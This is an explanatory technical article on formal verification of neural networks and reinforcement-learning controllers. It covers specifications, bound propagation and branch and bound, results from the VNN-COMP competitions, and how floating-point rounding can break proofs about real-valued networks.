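# Formal guarantees for neural network software and for policies learned by reinforcement learning

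## What a formal guarantee for a learned component states

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise written requirement. Engineers routinely apply it to integrated circuits and conventional programs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the method to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short factorial routine always stops and returns the right number. A neural network is also a program, but an algorithm produced its rules by adjusting numerical parameters until the outputs fitted a large collection of examples, rather than a person writing them. A formal guarantee for such a component is a proved statement about all of its behaviour under stated conditions.

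### Networks and specifications

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function from one list of numbers to another. The inputs, such as the brightness values of an image or the readings of a sensor, pass through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and then typically applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input and one output and computes max(0, 2x + 1).

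Developers normally judge a network by its accuracy on examples held back from training. If those examples are a fair random sample of the inputs the network will receive in use, the score can be used to estimate its average error rate. It doesn't establish whether the network will be correct on any particular input outside the sample. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that even the most accurate image classifiers can change their output after pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

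A proof needs something definite to prove. For the factorial routine, mathematics supplies a full definition of the right answer. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what makes an image a picture of a cat, and Albarghouthi concludes that proving complete correctness is unrealistic for tasks of this kind. People can still write down partial requirements. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of such a specification:

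x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

In words: for every input x in the set D_in, the output f(x) lies in the set D_out. The condition on inputs is the precondition and the condition on outputs is the postcondition. The most studied case is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave the classification alone:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

Here c is one chosen image, ε limits the size of the change, and arg max selects the class with the highest score. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the precondition can admit the infinite set of images in which no pixel differs from c by more than 0.1. The formula covers only images near c, so each chosen image needs its own proof. It also compares f(x) with f(c) rather than with the correct label, so a network that labels c and all its neighbours "cupboard" satisfies the specification whatever c shows.

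A counterexample is a concrete input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, the weighted sum 2x + 1 is between −1 and 3, so the output max(0, 2x + 1) is between 0 and 3. This calculation, an instance of bound propagation, proves the output bounds for infinitely many inputs. If the postcondition required an output of at most 2, x = 1 would be a counterexample because it yields 3.

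A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if it never returns true for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its class. A tool that always returns unknown is therefore sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define completeness more loosely, as returning true for every true property, and point out that a search for counterexamples meets this definition if it returns true whenever it finds none. Such a tool proves nothing, however thorough the search, so soundness is the property that matters for a safety claim.

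Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A verdict of true is harder to check because it concerns inputs that nobody has run. Some tools therefore supply a certificate, such as a function or a written-out proof, whose existence implies that the specification holds and which a simpler program can check. Seshia (2012), in *Sciduction*, describes the same arrangement for formal verification in general, with a counterexample for a "no" and, in some tools, a certificate for a "yes". For neural networks, reaching a "yes" takes a lot of computation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the decision problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, which means that the running time of every known complete method can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

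### Policies and closed loops

According to Seshia, a verification problem consists of a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The environment model matters little for a classifier of single images, but a guarantee for a controller depends almost entirely on it.

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent's environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a function P that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. A policy is then a function π from S to A, often computed by a neural network. The policy and the environment form a closed loop, because each action changes the state and the new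 state is the policy's next input. The resulting sequence of states is called a trajectory.

Specifications for a closed loop concern whole trajectories. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) considers reach-avoid tasks, in which a trajectory succeeds if it reaches a goal state after finitely many steps without entering an unsafe state on the way. A standard way to prove that a system avoids unsafe states is to find an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. If the invariant contains no unsafe state, the system is always safe. Where chance affects the next state, similar guarantees about probabilities come from supermartingale certificates, which are functions of the state whose expected value does not rise.

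### One car and five levels of claim

A claim about a learned controller can be about the network as a function on real numbers, the floating-point program that computes it, the machine that runs the program, the closed loop of controller and environment, or a family of tasks. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) contains an example small enough to follow from level to level.

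A car drives along a straight road in a cross-wind. At every time step the wind speed shifts by at most 1 unit, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. A neural network receives the new reading and the previous one and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, however long it drives. The specification for the network alone is that, whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

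−1.25 < c + 2·s_now − s_prev < 1.25

where s_now and s_prev are the two readings. The formula contains no road, no wind and no passage of time. Marabou, a network verifier, can check it in isolation.

Safety takes a second argument. In the model, each step adds the velocity and the wind speed to the car's position, so the next move equals the last move plus c plus the new shift in the wind. Substitute the limits on c, write each reading as the true position plus an error e, and the earlier positions cancel:

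p_next = e_prev − 2·e_now + d + w

Here the magnitude of d is less than 1.25, and that of w, the shift in the wind, is at most 1. The magnitude of the right-hand side is therefore less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. This means the car is less than 3 units from the middle of the road and the next reading is below 3.25, so the precondition of the network's specification holds again at the next step. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air, therefore stays within 3 units of the middle forever.

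Daggitt and colleagues write the general pattern as

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

where N is the network, S the conventional software around it, W the model of the world, ψ the specification of the network and Φ the requirement on the whole system. A network verifier proves the part before the ∧. The remainder, which holds for any function f that satisfies ψ, is work for an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks a proof which a person builds step by step. Neither part alone yields the safety of the car.

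Both parts treat c as an exact real number, but the program rounds after each operation. If rounding can shift c by up to 0.01, the bound on the position grows to 3.01 and a reading can reach 3.26. The specification does not cover that reading, so the argument fails. It can be repaired by proving the network property with 1.24 in place of 1.25 and separately proving that the program's output is always within 0.01 of the exact value. The second proof is about the program's rounded arithmetic and needs different tools.

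The guarantee also assumes a particular order of operations, because floating-point addition can give different results in different orders. Cordeiro and colleagues list several things that vary between machines, including parallel hardware, compilers that select algorithms automatically, and mathematical libraries with their own rounding. They call the difference between the verified network and the deployed one the "implementation gap". Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound the network's real-valued function and still fail to bound the deployed network's output.

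Cordeiro and colleagues describe a further mismatch, the embedding gap, between quantities in the world and the numbers that represent them. For example, a program may encode a yes/no switch as 1.0 or 0.0. To save computation, people often verify the whole interval from 0.0 to 1.0, so they may find a counterexample at a value such as 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any state of the switch.

The closed-loop theorem holds for a model in which the car moves in discrete steps and the wind and the sensor obey fixed limits. Daggitt and colleagues remark that continuous dynamics would describe the car better. If the wind can shift by 1.5 per step instead of 1, the bound on the position becomes 3.5 and a reading can reach 3.75. The network property is still true, but it no longer applies to every reading that can occur, so there is no proof that the car will stay on the road or that it will leave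 it.

A change of conditions like this one creates a new task, and a proof for one task does not automatically extend to the next. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal study orderly series of tasks, each generated from a base task by two update rules. One rule turns each task's goal region into the next task's, and the other does the same for the distribution of starting states. The unsafe states stay fixed. In one series, a car's start and goal both move one unit to the left from task to task, with the same obstacle in the way. A guarantee for the whole series would have to cover every task in it, including those the policy was not trained on.

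### Proof, statistical guarantee and measurement

A claim at any of these levels can rest on a proof, a statistical guarantee or a measurement. A proof covers every case that the specification admits. A statistical guarantee is a bound that holds with a stated confidence, given randomly drawn samples. A measurement describes what happened in the runs carried out.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has been a test case for these guarantees. In an early prototype, 45 small networks replace a very large lookup table and issue one of five advisories each second, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Most verification work on it checked single outputs, for example whether the networks command a turn when an intruder approaches head-on. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop of networks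 and aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Their method works backwards from near mid-air collisions and usually found a way to reach one in under a minute. In one case, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when a command turns it back.

Bak and Tran also ran ordinary simulations, in batches of 1.5 million random encounters. In 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude, they found an average of 17.07 unsafe runs per batch. In 100 batches with the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in 150 million, so at least 93 of those batches had none.

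Suppose an engineer had run only one of the clean batches and found zero failures in 1.5 million simulations. A standard calculation turns this result into a statistical guarantee. If n independent runs produce no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence the probability of failure is below about 3/n, which here is two in a million. This bound is correct even though the collisions exist. In the vertically closing encounters, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in an unsafe simulation, but the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second. The bound also depends on the mix of encounters that the simulator draws, which differs from the mix in real traffic.

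Under the same ideal assumptions, Bak and Tran proved that no collisions occur when the system's own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It holds for a modified system that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, but does not carry over to the original system.

Probability can also appear inside a proof. For example, a theorem that a policy reaches its goal with probability at least 0.99 in a given Markov decision process is deduced from the model, without sampling. Conversely, a certificate can be used for empirical measurement. Subramanian and colleagues train a function on demonstrated trajectories, and if it meets the paper's conditions exactly, those trajectories provably solve their tasks. On unseen tasks, they count how often a policy's trajectory violates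 the conditions. Fewer violations correlated with more solved tasks in their experiments, but this does not prove that a policy will solve a new task.

### The senses of "inductive"

The literature uses the word "inductive" in three senses. In the oldest, induction is inference from particular instances to a general rule, and Seshia notes that such an inference makes its conclusion only likely. Machine learning is typically inductive in this sense, and so is inductive synthesis, the construction of programs from examples. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) contrasts formal inductive synthesis, in which the finished program has to satisfy a formal specification, with ordinary machine learning, which tolerates noisy data and some error. In a popular version of formal inductive synthesis, a learner proposes a program, a checker searches for a counterexample,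 and the learner tries again with that counterexample added to its data. The learner only proposes candidates, so the guarantee comes from the final check, which is deductive.

An inductive invariant is named after mathematical induction. It is a set of states that contains every starting state, and every step from a state in the set stays in the set, as with the car's readings below 3.25. These two conditions prove that the system never leaves the set.

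An inductive task family is a sequence of tasks in which a fixed rule produces each task from the one before. Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, train a function that generates a policy for each task in such a sequence. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) defines the aim as zero-shot generalisation, meaning that the policies should meet their specifications with high probability on many of the unseen tasks without further training. Its training set always includes the first and last tasks, so every unseen task lies between two training tasks. Despite the word "inductive", the definition does not require a proof by induction along the sequence, which would have to show that if the policy generated for task i succeeds, the policy generated for task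 i + 1 does too.

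## Proving properties of the network as a mathematical function

A network verifier takes the trained weights as given and treats the network as an exact function on real numbers. It checks whether any input in D_in leads to an output outside D_out. Most verifiers reduce this to a question about a single number. For robustness, that number is the margin by which the chosen class's score exceeds a rival's. The specification holds if the margin is positive for every permitted input and every rival. Because the margin is a weighted sum of outputs, the verifier can add it to the network as an extra layer and look for a guaranteed lower bound on that layer's output.

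The exact minimum can take very long to find, because each ReLU follows one formula for negative inputs and another for positive ones. Verifiers therefore begin with a quick bound that may be too low, and tighten it only if it fails to settle the question. A function with a single ReLU is enough to show the stages:

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

For negative x this equals −0.5x and for positive x it equals 0.5x, so y always lies between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the specification requires y ≥ −0.1. The network satisfies this requirement, but a verifier has to prove it without plotting the curve, since nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs.

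### Intervals

The simplest form of bound propagation passes an interval through each operation in turn. If x is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and −0.5x is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives

−0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1.5

The result is sound because it contains the true range, but it is four times as wide. The lower end combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with −0.5x = −0.5, which requires x = 1, and no single x satisfies both. Interval arithmetic does not track that the two terms depend on the same input. In a deep network, where all the neurons of a layer share their inputs, this loss of precision tends to grow from layer to layer. The bound of −0.5 neither proves nor refutes y ≥ −0.1, so a verifier that stopped here would return "unknown".

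### Straight lines around the ReLU

A linear relaxation preserves the dependence on x by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the verifier already knows that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is exactly linear, and researchers call it stable. Only when l < 0 < u does the verifier have to approximate:

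αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line runs through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. Substituting it for ReLU(x) gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0.5x = 0.5. Substituting the lower line, 0.5x, gives y ≥ 0.5x − 0.5x = 0. The x cancels in both cases, and the two bounds match the true range of y.

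In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum over the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The minimum of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to compute, because the verifier can set each input separately to whichever end of its interval makes its term smallest. The verifier computes the limits l and u of each hidden neuron beforehand in the same way.

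### Choosing the slopes

The exact lower bound in the example depended on a lucky choice of slope. With α = 0 the verifier gets y ≥ −0.5x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. With α = 1 it gets y ≥ 0.5x, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1. Both bounds are valid but no better than the one from intervals. For a general slope, the lower bound is the minimum of (α − 0.5)x over the interval, which is −|α − 0.5|. Any slope between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore proves the specification.

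A verifier can find such a slope by gradient ascent. Starting from α = 0, it finds that a small increase in α raises the bound by the same amount, so it keeps increasing α until the gain stops at 0.5. In a large network, it adjusts the slopes of thousands of neurons together, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness.

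### Splitting into cases

For many networks, no choice of slopes gives tight enough bounds, so the verifier has to split the problem. In the example, it splits at x = 0. The ReLU is linear in each half, so there is no slope to tune. The output is y = −0.5x on the left and y = 0.5x on the right, and its range in each half is 0 to 0.5.

Branch and bound repeats this systematically. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and computes a bound for each. It closes the case if the bound satisfies the specification and otherwise splits it in two. The search ends when the verifier finds a counterexample, which shows that the property is false, or when the list is empty, which shows that it is true. Once a case fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network is linear within it, and the verifier can decide the case exactly by solving a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints).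 The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks. With n unstable neurons, however, there can be 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. Verification succeeds only when good bounds close cases early, while most of the neurons are still undecided.

Poor bounds make splitting slow even in the small example. On a piece from 0 to b, plain intervals give ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and −0.5x ≥ −0.5b, so the lower bound on y is −0.5b. The verifier can therefore prove y ≥ −0.1 once b is at most 0.2, but it can't prove the true statement y ≥ 0 however often it halves the piece.

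A verifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. Halving input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but halving the range of one pixel out of 3,072 changes very little. For images, verifiers usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off. A condition such as "this neuron in the third layer is on" doesn't correspond to a smaller box of inputs, so the verifier has to add it to the bound in some other way. One way is to add a multiple of the condition. Take the case x ≥ 0 in the example and suppose the verifier still has to minimise over the whole interval from −1 to 1. Then y = 0.5x gives a bound of only −0.5. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression:

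y ≥ 0.5x − βx

With β = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0, which is the exact bound. As with the slopes, the verifier can find β by gradient ascent, and every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

The annual competition VNN-COMP makes it possible to compare tools that use different combinations of these techniques. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 186 ACAS Xu questions, of which 139 are true properties. SuperSimple, which uses linear relaxation with optimised slopes and no splitting, proved 54 of the 139. Agate, an early prototype that combines plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85. The leading tool combines optimised relaxations with splitting and proved all 139. The three tools differ in hardware and maturity, so the mathematics alone does not explain the gaps.

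### NP-completeness

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made ACAS Xu the standard test by using it to demonstrate one of the first complete verifiers. The paper also proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a counterexample exists for a given ReLU network and a specification written with linear inequalities.

The proof turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a, or not b, or c", and solving it means finding true/false values for the variables that make every clause true. No known method solves every such puzzle quickly, and one that did would make it possible to solve every other problem in NP quickly too. Ladner and colleagues describe SAT ReLU, a set of test networks that Edoardo Manino built from random puzzles, using building blocks inspired by those of Katz and colleagues. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses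 becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons.

One construction with exactly these numbers is easy to check. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes the neuron ReLU(b − a − c), which outputs 1 if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only combination that makes the clause false, and outputs 0 otherwise. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in the puzzle. Two more neurons per variable exclude them through the expression

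ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. The second output is the sum of these expressions. An input solves the puzzle if its first output is at least 1 and its second is at most 0. If the specification forbids such outputs, any solution is also a counterexample to the specification, so proving the specification means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

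If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then no complete verifier can therefore run in polynomial time on every network. This is a worst-case result, so the networks people build may not be among the hard ones. Incomplete methods can still be fast on every network. A single pass of bound propagation is one example, and the theorem implies only that it will fail to prove some true properties.

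Even puzzles of this kind can be manageable at moderate size. SAT ReLU contains 100 networks with up to 100 variables each, half with a solution and half without. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 correctly. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties. On ACAS Xu, the first verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186. The leading tool typically took less than three seconds per problem.

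### alpha-beta-CROWN and two other designs

That tool is alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a team led by Huan Zhang and Xiangru Zhong at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In the name, CROWN refers to the backward pass with linear relaxations, alpha to the optimised slopes, and beta to the multipliers for split neurons. These calculations consist of large matrix operations, so the tool can bound many cases at once on a graphics processor. It also adds linear inequalities, called cutting planes, to rule out combinations of neuron values that the relaxation permits but the network can never produce. For some smaller networks, it calls a mixed-integer solver, which represents each undecided ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1.

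*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the team's description of a newer addition, Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of an open case that cannot contain a counterexample. The team says this cut the total running time of stability proofs for neural controllers by more than half.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, builds on a different kind of tool, the solvers used for logic puzzles. It treats "this neuron is on" as a true/false variable. A logic engine chooses values for these variables, while a second component uses bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. Suppose the engine has assumed that neuron 3 is on, neuron 7 is off and neuron 12 is on, and the bounds exclude a counterexample. Ordinary branch and bound would close this case and go on to the next. NeuralSAT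 also works out which assumptions excluded the counterexample. If those about neurons 3 and 12 were enough, it records that the two cannot both be on in any counterexample, and skips every later case with that combination. Its developers stress that it runs without tuning for each benchmark, which they say many other tools need.

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes, sets that describe every quantity as a weighted sum of shared unknowns. In the worked example, x is an unknown e between −1 and 1. The ReLU becomes 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e′, where the new unknown e′, also between −1 and 1, represents the approximation error. Subtracting 0.5x removes e and leaves y = 0.25 + 0.25e′, so y again ranges from exactly 0 to 0.5. PyRAT's developers also state that its results on ordinary processors account for rounding, which many proofs about real-valued functions do not.

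### The competition and its scoring

Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks in July 2026, and alpha-beta-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck followed with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6, NeuralSAT with 1,725.5 and NNV with 1,149.5. The first three places were the same in an extended track of six more benchmarks. Altogether, the benchmarks contained 3,618 questions about 553 networks.

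Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes and optimised slopes, with what its developers call a "maybe new" branch-and-bound solver. Vibecheck received no penalties for wrong answers, which is evidence about the questions it was asked but doesn't prove that the program is sound.

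The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three machines. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors and one graphics card each. Each question has its own time limit, and the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. An answer of "unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing. A tool that guessed would therefore have to be right more than 93.75 per cent of the time to gain points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

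The penalty decided third place in 2026. On safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 correctly, but 86 penalties took its total below zero, so it scored 0 on the benchmark. If it had returned "unknown" on those 86, it would have gained 89.2 points and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

For most questions, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools give different answers, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run it through the network themselves. In 2026 they stopped allowing any numerical tolerance on the input. If the output violates the specification only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers cannot use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, a tool that wrongly reports a proof normally gets 10 points, the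 same as for a correct one.

Some of the results listed as "verified" are therefore not proofs. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On one benchmark of 32 questions, SobolBox scored 100, the same as alpha-beta-CROWN. NNV includes a method for larger networks that can give only probabilistic guarantees. A high ranking shows that a tool is usually right, but whether a particular verdict is a proof depends on the method used.

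The 2025 edition used the same hardware and points, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues list alpha-beta-CROWN first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Alternative scoring would have swapped NNV and nnenum. Seven of the nine extended benchmarks moved to the regular track in 2026, which means at least half of the participants had voted for them.

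### Network size and unsolved questions

In both years the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The following results for alpha-beta-CROWN come from Ladner and colleagues. "Open" means the tool gave no answer in time.

| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
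| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, image classification | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
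| Challenging Certified Training, image classification | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The largest network was among those for which alpha-beta-CROWN settled every question, while 77 questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters remained open. Difficulty depends heavily on the size of the set of permitted inputs and on how many ReLUs remain unstable within it. The VGGNet16 questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a small change leaves most of the network stable. The Relusplitter benchmark tests the effect of instability directly by rewriting networks to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. For example, as long as z is positive, ReLU(z) equals ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2. If z can fall on either side of 2, this replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. The benchmark's 120 questions cover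 both original and rewritten networks. Vibecheck and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 96 true properties, while PyRAT proved 70 and SuperSimple proved 28.

Over the whole regular track, alpha-beta-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions correctly, or 94 per cent. Almost a third of the questions come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without safeNLP the share is 91 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the choice of questions. The benchmark for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet excludes every image that basic CROWN could verify, which explains why SuperSimple proved nothing on either. Other choices make the task easier, such as the camera rotations of 0.00025 degrees in a benchmark for indoor robots.

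The best tool answered at least half of the questions in every benchmark, but three benchmarks stand out. On the traffic-sign benchmark, no tool proved any property, and every correct answer was a counterexample. This may be partly because these networks replace the ReLU with a step function that jumps from −1 to 1, which straight lines can enclose only loosely.

On the vision transformer benchmark, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining questions may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Until someone independently confirms its 200 results, 123 is the safer figure for what verifiers can prove on this benchmark. The scoring rules could not account for this doubt, and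 38.5 of the 56 points that alpha-beta-CROWN lost were on this benchmark.

Konstantin Kaulen built the third benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, from image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. He ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer. He then picked 60 questions covering a range of difficulty, including 18 from the runs without an answer. In the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 of the 60. Vibecheck found a counterexample for one of the other 22 in 4.2 seconds.

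Kaulen's preliminary runs also show that timeouts can prevent developers from learning which of two networks is more robust. He compared a standard and a wider version of the same classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2/255. The standard version classified 83.54 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 66.04 per cent. The wider version was more accurate, at 85.37 per cent, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.28 per cent. The verifier timed out on 14.33 per cent of images for the wider version and 6.58 per cent for the standard one. If both networks are robust on every image that timed out, the wider one is more robust overall, at 74.61 per cent against 72.62 per cent.

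## How floating-point arithmetic invalidates proofs about real numbers

alpha-beta-CROWN and most of its competitors prove statements about networks that compute with exact real numbers. The deployed network works with rounded numbers, so it can violate a specification that the exact network satisfies.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural network software usually stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, float32. It works like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, an exponent and 24 significant binary digits. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore grow as the numbers grow in magnitude. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.00000012, and just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it is 2. After each operation, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest available number. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is zero.

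Suppose a program adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in float32. If it adds from left to right, the exact first sum is 16,777,217, which lies halfway between two adjacent float32 numbers and rounds to 16,777,216, so the total is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the total is 1, the exact answer. Szász and colleagues give a similar example for the 64-bit format, float64, with 2⁵³ in place of 16,777,216 (2²⁴).

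A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order depends on the software and the hardware. There are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time, so nobody can check every order separately. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound that holds for all of them. Apart from a tiny extra term for results very close to zero, a sum of n products satisfies

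|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ for float32, and γₙ is close to nu when nu is small. In the example, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to about 33.6 million, so the bound is about 6. The actual error was 0 or 1, depending on the order. The bound is much larger than the total because it depends on the size of the individual terms, including those that cancel.

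### SoftSign

The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but Manino and colleagues show that a one-line float32 program for it sometimes does. At x = 15, the program computes 15/16 = 0.9375 exactly. At x = 15.00000286, three float32 steps higher, it returns 0.93749994.

Rounding the denominator causes the fault. The exact value of |x| + 1 is 16.00000286, which falls halfway between two float32 numbers because the gaps between them are twice as wide above 16 as just below it. The tie rule rounds it up to 16.00000381. The denominator has now grown by more than the numerator, enough to pull the quotient below 0.9375, and the division rounds to the next float32 number down. In exact arithmetic, the quotient would have risen by about 0.00000001.

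A verifier that treats SoftSign as a function on real numbers will correctly report that it never decreases, but the floating-point program that computes it will still violate this property. NeuroCodeBench, Manino and colleagues' collection of test cases for software verifiers, includes this program. Whether such a small error can grow into a serious fault depends on the rest of the network.

### Inputs that contradict a verifier

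Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to search for such failures systematically. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used MIPVerify for the proofs, a complete verifier built on a commercial solver that computes in floating point.

Their search started from an image that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened it until darkening it by a further factor of 0.0000001 would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer. After that change, the winning class's lead was often about as small as the rounding error. Staying within the permitted range, they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels and kept those that reduced the lead. If the deployed network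 changed its answer, they had a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as true.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset, using five ways of computing the network's convolution layers in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Of the 82 successes, 32 involved the Winograd algorithm, which speeds up convolutions but increases rounding errors. Jia and Rinard had deliberately adjusted the images to be at the edge of robustness, so these rates do not estimate how many ordinary proofs are wrong.

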